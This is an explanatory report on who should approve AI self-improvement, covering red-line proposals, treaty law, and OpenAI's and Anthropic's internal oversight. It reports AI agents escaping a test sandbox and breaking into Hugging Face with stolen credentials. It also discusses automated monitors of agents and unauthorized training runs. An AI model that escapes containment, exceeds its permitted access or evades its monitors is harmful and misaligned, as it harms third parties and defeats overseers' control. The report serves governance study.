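# Who may authorize AI self-improvement: developers, national regulators or international bodies

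## The rule against unapproved AI self-improvement and the three possible approvers

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make the same system, or its successors, more capable. It is already ordinary practice at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, where models write much of the code and run many of the experiments that go into the next model. The possible end point is full recursive self-improvement (full RSI), in which AI systems design and build successive, more capable systems with no human involvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that full RSI could do enormous good in science and health care but might also increase the risk of humans losing control over AI.

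Some scientists want an international ban on AI self-improvement unless humans approve it. A short version of this proposal came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Western and Chinese researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes several red lines, meaning behaviours or uses of AI that a rule would prohibit either outright or unless a stated condition is met. One would forbid any AI to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a company could not escape the rule by giving the improved system a new name.

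The rule requires explicit human approval but does not specify which human must give it. An engineer who starts a training run is human, and her approval is explicit. The same is true of a chief executive, a civil servant in a licensing office, or the delegates to an international council. Read literally, the rule lets a company satisfy an international prohibition by approving its own work. The requirement for human "assistance" rules out a process with no people in it, even if people approved it beforehand, but it does not restrict who employs the people assisting.

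### From AI-written code to full RSI

An approver would need to know what it was approving, but AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) differently. Mint, citing the Associated Press, reports that some leading companies use it whenever AI feeds back into model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) defines it broadly, as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Two months earlier, the company had used "fully autonomous RSI" for the narrower sense and written that it was not happening.

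Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues count AI that creates or curates training data for its successors as a form of recursive improvement, and think this is plausibly under way. A ban on unapproved "RSI" could therefore cover nearly everything a frontier developer does, or nothing it does yet, depending on how the drafters define the term.

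A scale describes AI's role in building AI better than a yes-or-no term. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, without a human, it finds the problem, works out what to do, and builds, tests and deploys a solution.

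It would be natural to put the danger line at AL5, but there is an argument that the line may lie lower. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, people included, and derives a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the formula's value is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The value can exceed 1 while humans are still involved, and just above 1 the process may look like ordinary fast progress.

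Burtsev's model also lets laboratories learn from each other. To use made-up figures, two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and pass on improvements that add 0.3 at the other, which brings the combined number to 1.1. Each laboratory's manager could correctly find that their own laboratory is below 1, and together they could approve a process that is above it. The model is theoretical, and Burtsev offers its scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. If it is roughly right, though, approvers need to assess the laboratories together rather than one company at a time.

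### What people approve today

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using Claude agents. According to Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, which relays The Wall Street Journal, one agent went through internal messages and documents to identify about 15,000 tasks, another investigated how staff and models had done them, and a third scored the AI's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

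OpenAI announced on 6 September, in the first of its two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the November report, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Perhaps more telling, the same article reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but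 described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but METR cautioned that this share is uncertain and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The speed-up estimate is also shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4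 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

So people are still in charge of the research, but they do not approve most of what happens in it. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action they took, usually within seconds. It made more than a billion decisions that month, about one in 47,000 of them to block an action. A separate system reviews agents' work afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to humans. If "explicit human approval" meant a person's consent to each action, Anthropic would already be far outside the rule, and no staff of any size could bring it into compliance.

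Human approval has to apply to larger decisions. According to OpenAI's September report, people there "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", which is a workable list. Under a rule, a step would be a decision of that size, such as to start a large training run that AI agents designed or to give a new model control of the research that produces the next one.

### Approval, notification, audit and advice

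Approval is a decision without which a step may not go ahead. Public debate runs it together with three weaker things.

Notification means that a developer tells somebody what it is doing. OpenAI wants a notification rule that would legally require AI companies to track and publicly report indicators of RSI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence now depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The public would learn more under OpenAI's rule, but it would not be able to stop anything a company reported.

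An audit is an outsider's examination of what the developer has done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually deep one, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, but it had no power to refuse a training run, whatever it found.

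Advice is a recommendation that the recipient may ignore. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Her reading was advice, so nobody was obliged to act on it.

### Three candidates, and an example with invented numbers

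The first candidate is the developer, whose managers, committee, board or trust give internal approval. They know the system better than any outsider and can decide within days. The second is a licensing regulator in the host state, the state on whose territory or under whose law the developer works. The law requires the developer to get this public authority's permission before taking a step. The third is a multilateral body, answerable to many states, including those with no developer of their own. IDAIS moved towards the last two in a later statement from Venice, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The statement calls for developers to demonstrate to "domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines, and for an international body to set standards for how states enforce this. Whether an unconvinced authority could forbid the step depends on how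 one reads "demonstrate".

An arithmetic example with invented numbers suggests that it matters which of the approvers decides, even if all three are honest and competent.

Suppose a developer wants to take a self-improvement step that has a 0.2% chance of causing $100 trillion in worldwide harm. The expected harm (probability times size) is $200 billion. The developer stands to gain $10 billion. In a disaster it can lose no more than it is worth, $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $2 billion. The host state gains $100 billion, including the developer's profit, and bears a quarter of the expected harm, or $50 billion. The rest of the world gains nothing and bears the other $150 billion.

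| Party | Gain | Expected harm it bears | Net | Highest chance of disaster it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10bn | $2bn | +$8bn | 1% |
| Host state, developer included | $100bn | $50bn | +$50bn | 0.4% |
| Rest of the world | $0 | $150bn | −$150bn | 0% |
| World as a whole | $100bn | $200bn | −$100bn | 0.1% |

On the same evidence, the developer and the host state approve but the world as a whole would refuse, even though nobody has miscalculated or hidden anything. The last column divides each party's gain by what it would lose if the disaster happened. By this measure, the developer tolerates ten times the risk that the world would, and the host state four times.

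The example makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone agrees on the 0.2% risk, but METR's researchers could not determine even the current speed-up at one company. It assumes that each party counts only its own money, though a disaster would also affect executives personally and governments sometimes care about foreigners. It puts a price on harm, which is doubtful if the harm is a permanent loss of control. It also covers only one step, and a developer that took ten such steps would run a risk of nearly 2%.

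The answer changes if the step also brings the rest of the world $120 billion. The total gain is then $220 billion against $200 billion in expected harm, so the world as a whole should approve. But the other states would still lose $30 billion on balance. A multilateral body whose members vote their national interests would therefore refuse a step that is worth taking overall, unless the host state, which gains $50 billion on balance, paid the others to agree.

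The table leaves out the cost of refusal. If waiting costs the world $120 billion, for example because a less careful rival takes the same step first, then approving at an expected loss of $100 billion is the better choice. Developers will often make this argument, and sometimes they will be right. But the party asking for permission usually supplies the estimate of what delay would cost.

A body with good incentives can still judge badly. A multilateral body, for example, may be unable to distinguish this step from one with a 0.02% chance of the same disaster. The safer step has an expected harm of $20 billion and a gain of $100 billion, so a body that refuses both steps loses a net $80 billion. The developer could probably distinguish the two steps.

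### Six questions for any approver

A title such as "regulator" or "safety board" settles very little of this. Six questions get at what an approver can actually do:

1. Who decides? The answer should be an office or a committee, along with whoever appoints its members.
2. Can they refuse the step, or stop it once it has begun? Someone who can do neither is an auditor or an adviser.
3. What do they lose by refusing? In the example the developer gives up $8 billion and the host state $50 billion. International officials with no stake in the project would lose nothing, which may tempt them to refuse too much.
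4. What evidence do they see, and who picks it? Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have really automated their research. An approver who gets only benchmark scores could miss the thing that it exists to catch.
5. Whom does the decision bind? A board's refusal binds one company, and a regulator's binds the companies under its law. If laboratories amplify each other's gains as Burtsev's model allows, both may be too narrow.
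6. Who can review it? It might be a court, a legislature, or another state's regulator that declines to accept the finding. For a purely internal approval it may be nobody outside the company.

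## Public calls for red lines: who is meant to give the approval

Scientists and campaigners have published several calls for AI red lines since 2024. Most leave out the first of the six questions, who decides. The call that comes closest to answering it presents its answer only as something states "could" require.

### What the calls ask for

The signatories of the Beijing rule, at the IDAIS meeting of March 2024, did not say who should give approval, but they did have public institutions in mind. They also asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. They wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and proposed that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit found their regulation good enough. A government with these powers would know that a large training run was under way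 and could restrict the resulting model. But none of these proposals would require developers to get the government's consent before starting a run.

Six months later, in Venice, IDAIS went further and proposed an approval step. A developer whose model passes an "early-warning threshold", a level of capability at which it may be close to a red line, would write a safety case, which the signatories describe as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could then require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

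The Venice proposal answers some of the six questions. The experts decide, they can refuse, and a refusal binds one developer. They would judge a document that the developer wrote, though the signatories also want outside auditors to have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. But the signatories do not say who appoints or pays the experts, which probably determines what the experts would lose by refusing. If the developer picks and pays them, the arrangement is close to internal approval.

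The next two meetings did not pursue the idea. In July 2025 in Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Because the bans would be absolute, that body would have nothing to approve. The Shanghai meeting was mostly about AI deception. At the World AI Conference, held nearby at the same time, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned about loss of control through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The 2026 meeting in London produced a declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*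 (2026) mentions loss of control over AI only as one of the challenges ahead.

Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. In its press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argues that "fragmented national efforts" will not be enough, which seems to rule out leaving the matter to companies, or even to national regulators acting separately. But it left governments to decide what the red lines would be, and so also who, if anyone, could permit an exception.

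Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement, and little time is left. When the Call came out, The Verge Today listed some partial precedents, such as the European Union's bans on certain uses of AI and an agreement between the United States and China to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The closest thing to a new global institution since then may be the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states agreed to found in July 2026, according to DW. China says the organization will promote cooperation and global governance, a much looser aim than a prohibition. Xi Jinping also said laws and monitoring should ensure that AI is "always under human control", but he did not specify which humans either.

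A month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The Statement does not name anyone to decide whether these conditions have been met, and it is unclear whether a poll in one country would be enough to show public support. Still, it is stricter on companies than the Beijing rule, because a research director can sign an approval form but cannot supply public support alone.

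| Text | What it would stop | Who could allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI copying or improving itself | A human, with no further detail |
| Venice, September 2024 | Further training or deployment above an early-warning threshold | Independent experts, if a state requires them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Actions that AI must never take | Nobody |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Whatever governments agree on | Left to governments |
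| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Nobody in particular, once scientists agree and the public supports it |
| London, 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | No approval rule |

### Would a manager's signature satisfy a treaty?

None of these texts is a treaty. Suppose governments copied the Beijing sentence into one, and a research director at an AI company then signed a form letting several thousand AI agents design the company's next model and launch the training run, with engineers on hand to help. The host state could say that this complies with the treaty, while another state could object that the company had given itself permission.

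International lawyers would turn to Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). It requires them to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the rest of the treaty, including its preamble.

The wording supports the host state, because "human" marks a contrast with machines and a signed form is explicit. The Beijing rule also pairs approval with assistance. A civil servant might approve a training run, but the developer's engineers would assist with it, so it is natural to read both words as referring to people at the company. The drafters wrote "designers or regulators" in the red line on deception but did not mention regulators in the rule on approval.

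The other state might begin its argument with the word "approval". People usually get approval from somebody else, and a company that approves its own plan has only decided to go ahead. I think this argument is weaker than it sounds.

The word "approval" can cover decisions made within one company, such as a manager approving an engineer's plan. Under the Beijing rule, the AI system needs the approval, so any human counts as a separate party.

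Its better argument is about the purpose of the red lines, which the signatories wanted to be an "international coordination mechanism" against catastrophe for humanity as a whole. If every company can lift the ban for itself, states have not coordinated anything. The other four red lines seem to support this reading, since none of them mentions approval. A company could not authorize its model to help design biological weapons, so it would be odd if it could waive the rule on self-improvement by signing a form. The host state can reply that the red line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that an AI carries out "autonomously". On that view, the drafters were worried about machines acting without people, and the director's form removes that worry.

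The host state can also argue that, under its reading, the rule would still forbid full RSI and forbid an AI to improve itself without its developer's knowledge. So a tribunal could not easily conclude that this reading makes the treaty meaningless.

Courts are also reluctant to revise a treaty to serve its purpose. After the Second World War, the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania provided for three-member commissions to settle disputes. When the three governments refused to appoint their members, the International Court of Justice had to advise whether the UN Secretary-General could still appoint the third member, so that a commission of two could operate. In 1950 the Court advised that he could not, because its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". Reading a regulator into the words "human approval" would be a larger revision, since those treaties at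 least specified who should appoint whom.

Article 31 also lets interpreters consider what the parties later agree and do. If the parties had endorsed the Venice statement, it would be awkward for the objecting state, because saying that states "could require" independent experts to approve a safety case suggests that the Beijing rule did not already require it. Practice might matter more. If companies approved their own steps for several years and no state complained, the host state's reading would become the accepted one.

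The host state would probably win a dispute over the wording, because a company manager's approval would satisfy the sentence as IDAIS wrote it. Governments that want a different result would need to specify who must give approval. The treaties on whaling and ozone-depleting substances already say who may grant exceptions, and some draft AI treaties create a body to give approval.

### The host state still answers for the company

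Even if that argument succeeded, the host state would still be responsible. Treaties bind states, so "No AI system should" would have to become something like "each party shall ensure that no AI system". The company's government would owe the other governments a duty to control the company, which would have no obligations under the treaty itself.

International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. One covers companies that act on the state's instructions, and another covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The second could apply if a national law made developers the official approvers under the treaty. Another state could then argue that the research director was using a public power, and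 that every bad approval was therefore the host state's own breach.

Otherwise the host state is responsible for its failure to supervise. The standard is due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop people under the state's control from harming other states. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay about a pulp mill on the river they share, the International Court of Justice held that a state must adopt rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and exercise administrative control over private operators. A year later the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It said that the standard is stricter for riskier activities, and that a state cannot meet its duties just by signing a contract with the company.

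Due diligence requires competent supervision, so a government that had read and inspected nothing and had no power to intervene would probably fail the test, even if the director's signature were valid. A government could still let companies approve their own steps, as long as it saw the evidence and could intervene.

Article 6 of the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing harm across borders would oblige a state to require its own prior authorization for hazardous activities on its territory. If governments accepted this rule for AI self-improvement, a company's approval would not be enough by itself. However, the draft articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences", a description that fits a chemical plant better than an AI training run.

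State responsibility is also hard to rely on in practice, because an injured state needs a court whose jurisdiction the host state has accepted, and a judgment delivered after a loss of control would be of little use.

### What researchers have made of "human approval"

People close to IDAIS noticed the gap fairly early. In April 2025, Clymer, Duan and colleagues wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Several of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking.

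The group agreed on two thresholds. A developer reaches the first when going without AI agents would set back its software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. It reaches the second when AI agents could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with the help of only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

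By the first threshold, developers should understand in detail how they train and test their systems and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. By the second, they should secure their software against theft and quickly notify their home governments of any potentially catastrophic risk. The group also suggests that governments might need new legal powers to intervene rapidly where safety clearly requires it, which is closer to a power to stop a step than to approve one.

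The group seems to assume, without discussing it, that the developer is the approver. It wants developers to notice when their models start "unauthorized training runs", and the developer is the only party in the paper that could have authorized them. This is hardly a considered position on who should decide, since the paper explicitly covers only the bare minimum. The group also pointed out that in April 2025 the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models that companies used internally. The institutes could not have approved a self-improvement step because they would not have known about it.

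Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed individual researchers about the same subject for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 people and spoke with 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

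That is a high number, but the sample was not random. The interviewers found people through papers, workshops and personal contacts, and researchers who agree to an hour-long interview on this topic may worry about it more than those who decline. One author coded the interviews alone, and an AI model, Claude, helped to sort participants' positions into categories. The paper is also inconsistent in places. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at AI research for internal use. In the results section, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep them internal. By either count, many participants expected these systems to be out of sight of a regulator that looks only at released products.

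The researchers were divided on red lines. Some said that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less closely it tracks the intended danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, which one frontier-company researcher called "a nightmare", or thought that enforcement would require authoritarian surveillance. They also worried that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful.

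Naming an approver would help with some of these doubts. A former frontier-company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An approver, by contrast, can examine a particular step and see when a threshold no longer makes sense, but everyone then has to trust the approver. Naming an approver would do little for verification, because a company that hides a training run from inspectors can also hide it from a licensing office.

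Almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, which would again be notification rather than approval. The study does not show whom they would want to give approval, because the interviewers' list of questions did not cover this. One optional question was about a treaty that would bar AIs from copying or improving themselves autonomously. The study's definition of a red line, a limit that should trigger a big response "by AI developers or governments", also leaves open which of the two should act.

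### Why drafters might leave the approver open

The Beijing text may have left out who gives approval because that made agreement easier. This is a guess, as there is no public record of a dispute over the question. The signatories included Western and Chinese academics, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. If the text had required a regulator's approval, some of them might have asked which country's regulator. If it had required an international body's approval, governments might have been less receptive. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum project hosted the meeting, reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives the next day, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The explanation also fits what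 happened at a later expert meeting in Athens. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". If experts who favour red lines cannot fully agree on the list, they would probably find it even harder to agree on who may grant exceptions.

The better-supported explanation is that the drafters were thinking about machines acting alone. The heading over the Beijing rule is "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", and FAR.AI's account describes a ban on systems that can "autonomously" replicate or improve. If the fear is an AI that copies itself onto new servers, any responsible human could give the approval, so there is no reason to specify who.

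The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, whose contributors include the IDAIS co-founder Stuart Russell, distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI behaves, which apply whether or not a human asked for the behaviour. The Beijing rule combines the two. It reads like a limit on behaviour, but a human can waive it, so it matters which humans may do so, and the rule does not specify this.

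The signatories may also not have worked out who should give the approval. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Beijing statement, but *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, which he wrote with Guan and other colleagues, calls its red lines "somewhat ad hoc". The red lines the paper proposes instead are also unclear about who approves. AI may not change the rules that govern infrastructure unless "human operators" authorize it, while risky research, including self-improvement, needs oversight by "human authorities". The first term suggests employees and the second officials, but the paper defines neither.

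In March 2024 it was reasonable to worry mainly about an AI improving itself without being asked. Developers now deliberately use their models for this work, and when a company wants the improvement, the Beijing rule requires little more than the company's own consent.

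## OpenAI: approval by company executives and a board committee

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out its internal approval procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The current version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, but it does not appear to have published a replacement.

The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a policy requires new safeguards or a new decision.

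### High and Critical self-improvement

A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to this.

OpenAI requires strong security controls for models that reach High, mainly to protect them from thieves and intruders. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it internally on a large scale. The guidelines for self-improvement omit this second requirement, which is odd because self-improvement happens through internal use. Another part of the framework partly fills the gap by listing a report on safeguards against misbehaviour as a "potential response" for models that can act alone over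 long periods.

Critical means fully automated AI research, which is close to full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would recognise it by either of two signs. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in about four weeks, a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

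The sign based on speed would come late. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would build about three generations of models in the three months it needed to confirm the pattern. A fivefold speed-up is also a high threshold. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic, though from a later baseline, and in Burtsev's model, improvements can start to reinforce each other while progress still looks ordinary.

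A superhuman research scientist might appear sooner, but it is unclear what would count as one. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should give the public a criterion for distinguishing such models from a superhuman research scientist.

Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework therefore prohibits full RSI only until OpenAI has written the conditions for it, and nobody outside the company has to agree to those conditions.

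### How a decision reaches the chief executive

The procedure has five steps:

1. Staff test the model, using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends going ahead, testing further or strengthening the safeguards.
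4. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it.

The approver is therefore Sam Altman, the chief executive. The advisory group only gives advice, and company leadership can decide without consulting it. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair.

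The board can overrule Altman, but only if it learns of his decisions in time. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the advisory group's reports went to both the leadership and the board, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, the board's committee gets "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, which puts the board in a weaker position because directors have to know what to ask for.

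OpenAI's procedure covers training less thoroughly than release. It covers every frontier model planned for release, but internal agents only if they are a substantial advance. It applies during training if OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release, and OpenAI then chooses when to test. A manager could probably start an ordinary large training run without any of the five steps.

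OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI commits less firmly to involving the advisory group and the board's committee, writing only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee.

Two other provisions give the chief executive more discretion. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the chief executive is bound by thresholds that he or she can change. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

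This is largely voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit with Californian and European law, and said the framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

### What California and Delaware obtained

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted a new structure that would let it raise money more easily and make a profit. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept the plan. Both accepted it in October 2025, with conditions.

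According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, OpenAI promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations. The agreements also rely heavily on the Safety and Security Committee, a panel of four directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the for-profit company it controls. He may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about safety decisions. Altman left the committee in 2024, a year before the agreements.

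The committee's clearest power is over release. Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. Delaware's published terms also have the committee oversee safety practices in both development and deployment, and let it require mitigation even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit release. The strongest measure the terms explicitly include is halting a release. The committee might argue that "mitigation" includes stopping a training run, but OpenAI might dispute that reading.

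This matters more for self-improvement than for most risks, because a company could use each unreleased model to build the next one and go through several generations before the committee had a release to block.

It is also unclear how the committee uses its power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

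### The board that dismissed the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The directors had full legal authority to do this, and most of them had no shares in the company to protect.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered Altman a job. He was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

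The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dispute and concluded in March 2024 that it arose from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Blocking one release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees might accept it. Even so, 2023 is the only public case in which OpenAI's board refused something the executives badly wanted, and anyone who joins the Safety and Security Committee knows that most of the directors responsible lost their seats.

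The directors may have lost because they misjudged the consequences of refusing. Most of them held no shares, but the company's employees and Microsoft had a lot of money at stake. A board's formal power to refuse is effective only if the company will carry out the refusal.

### July and August 2026: the break-in and the first pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside. AI agents running on these models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done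 it.

OpenAI staff had approved a test, not an attack, on the assumption that the sandbox would hold. An outside approver who relied on the same assurance would probably have approved it too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping from the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, there was evidence for refusing approval before the attack, but only inside the company.

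On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, based on test results and expert assessments it had reviewed the night before. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed further pauses. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning runs meant to prepare models for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

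Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to bring the runs up to the company's requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The wait lasted until 28 August, when OpenAI started the large run. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. That is a substantial increase for a company short of computing power.

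Meanwhile it was unclear who was producing the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

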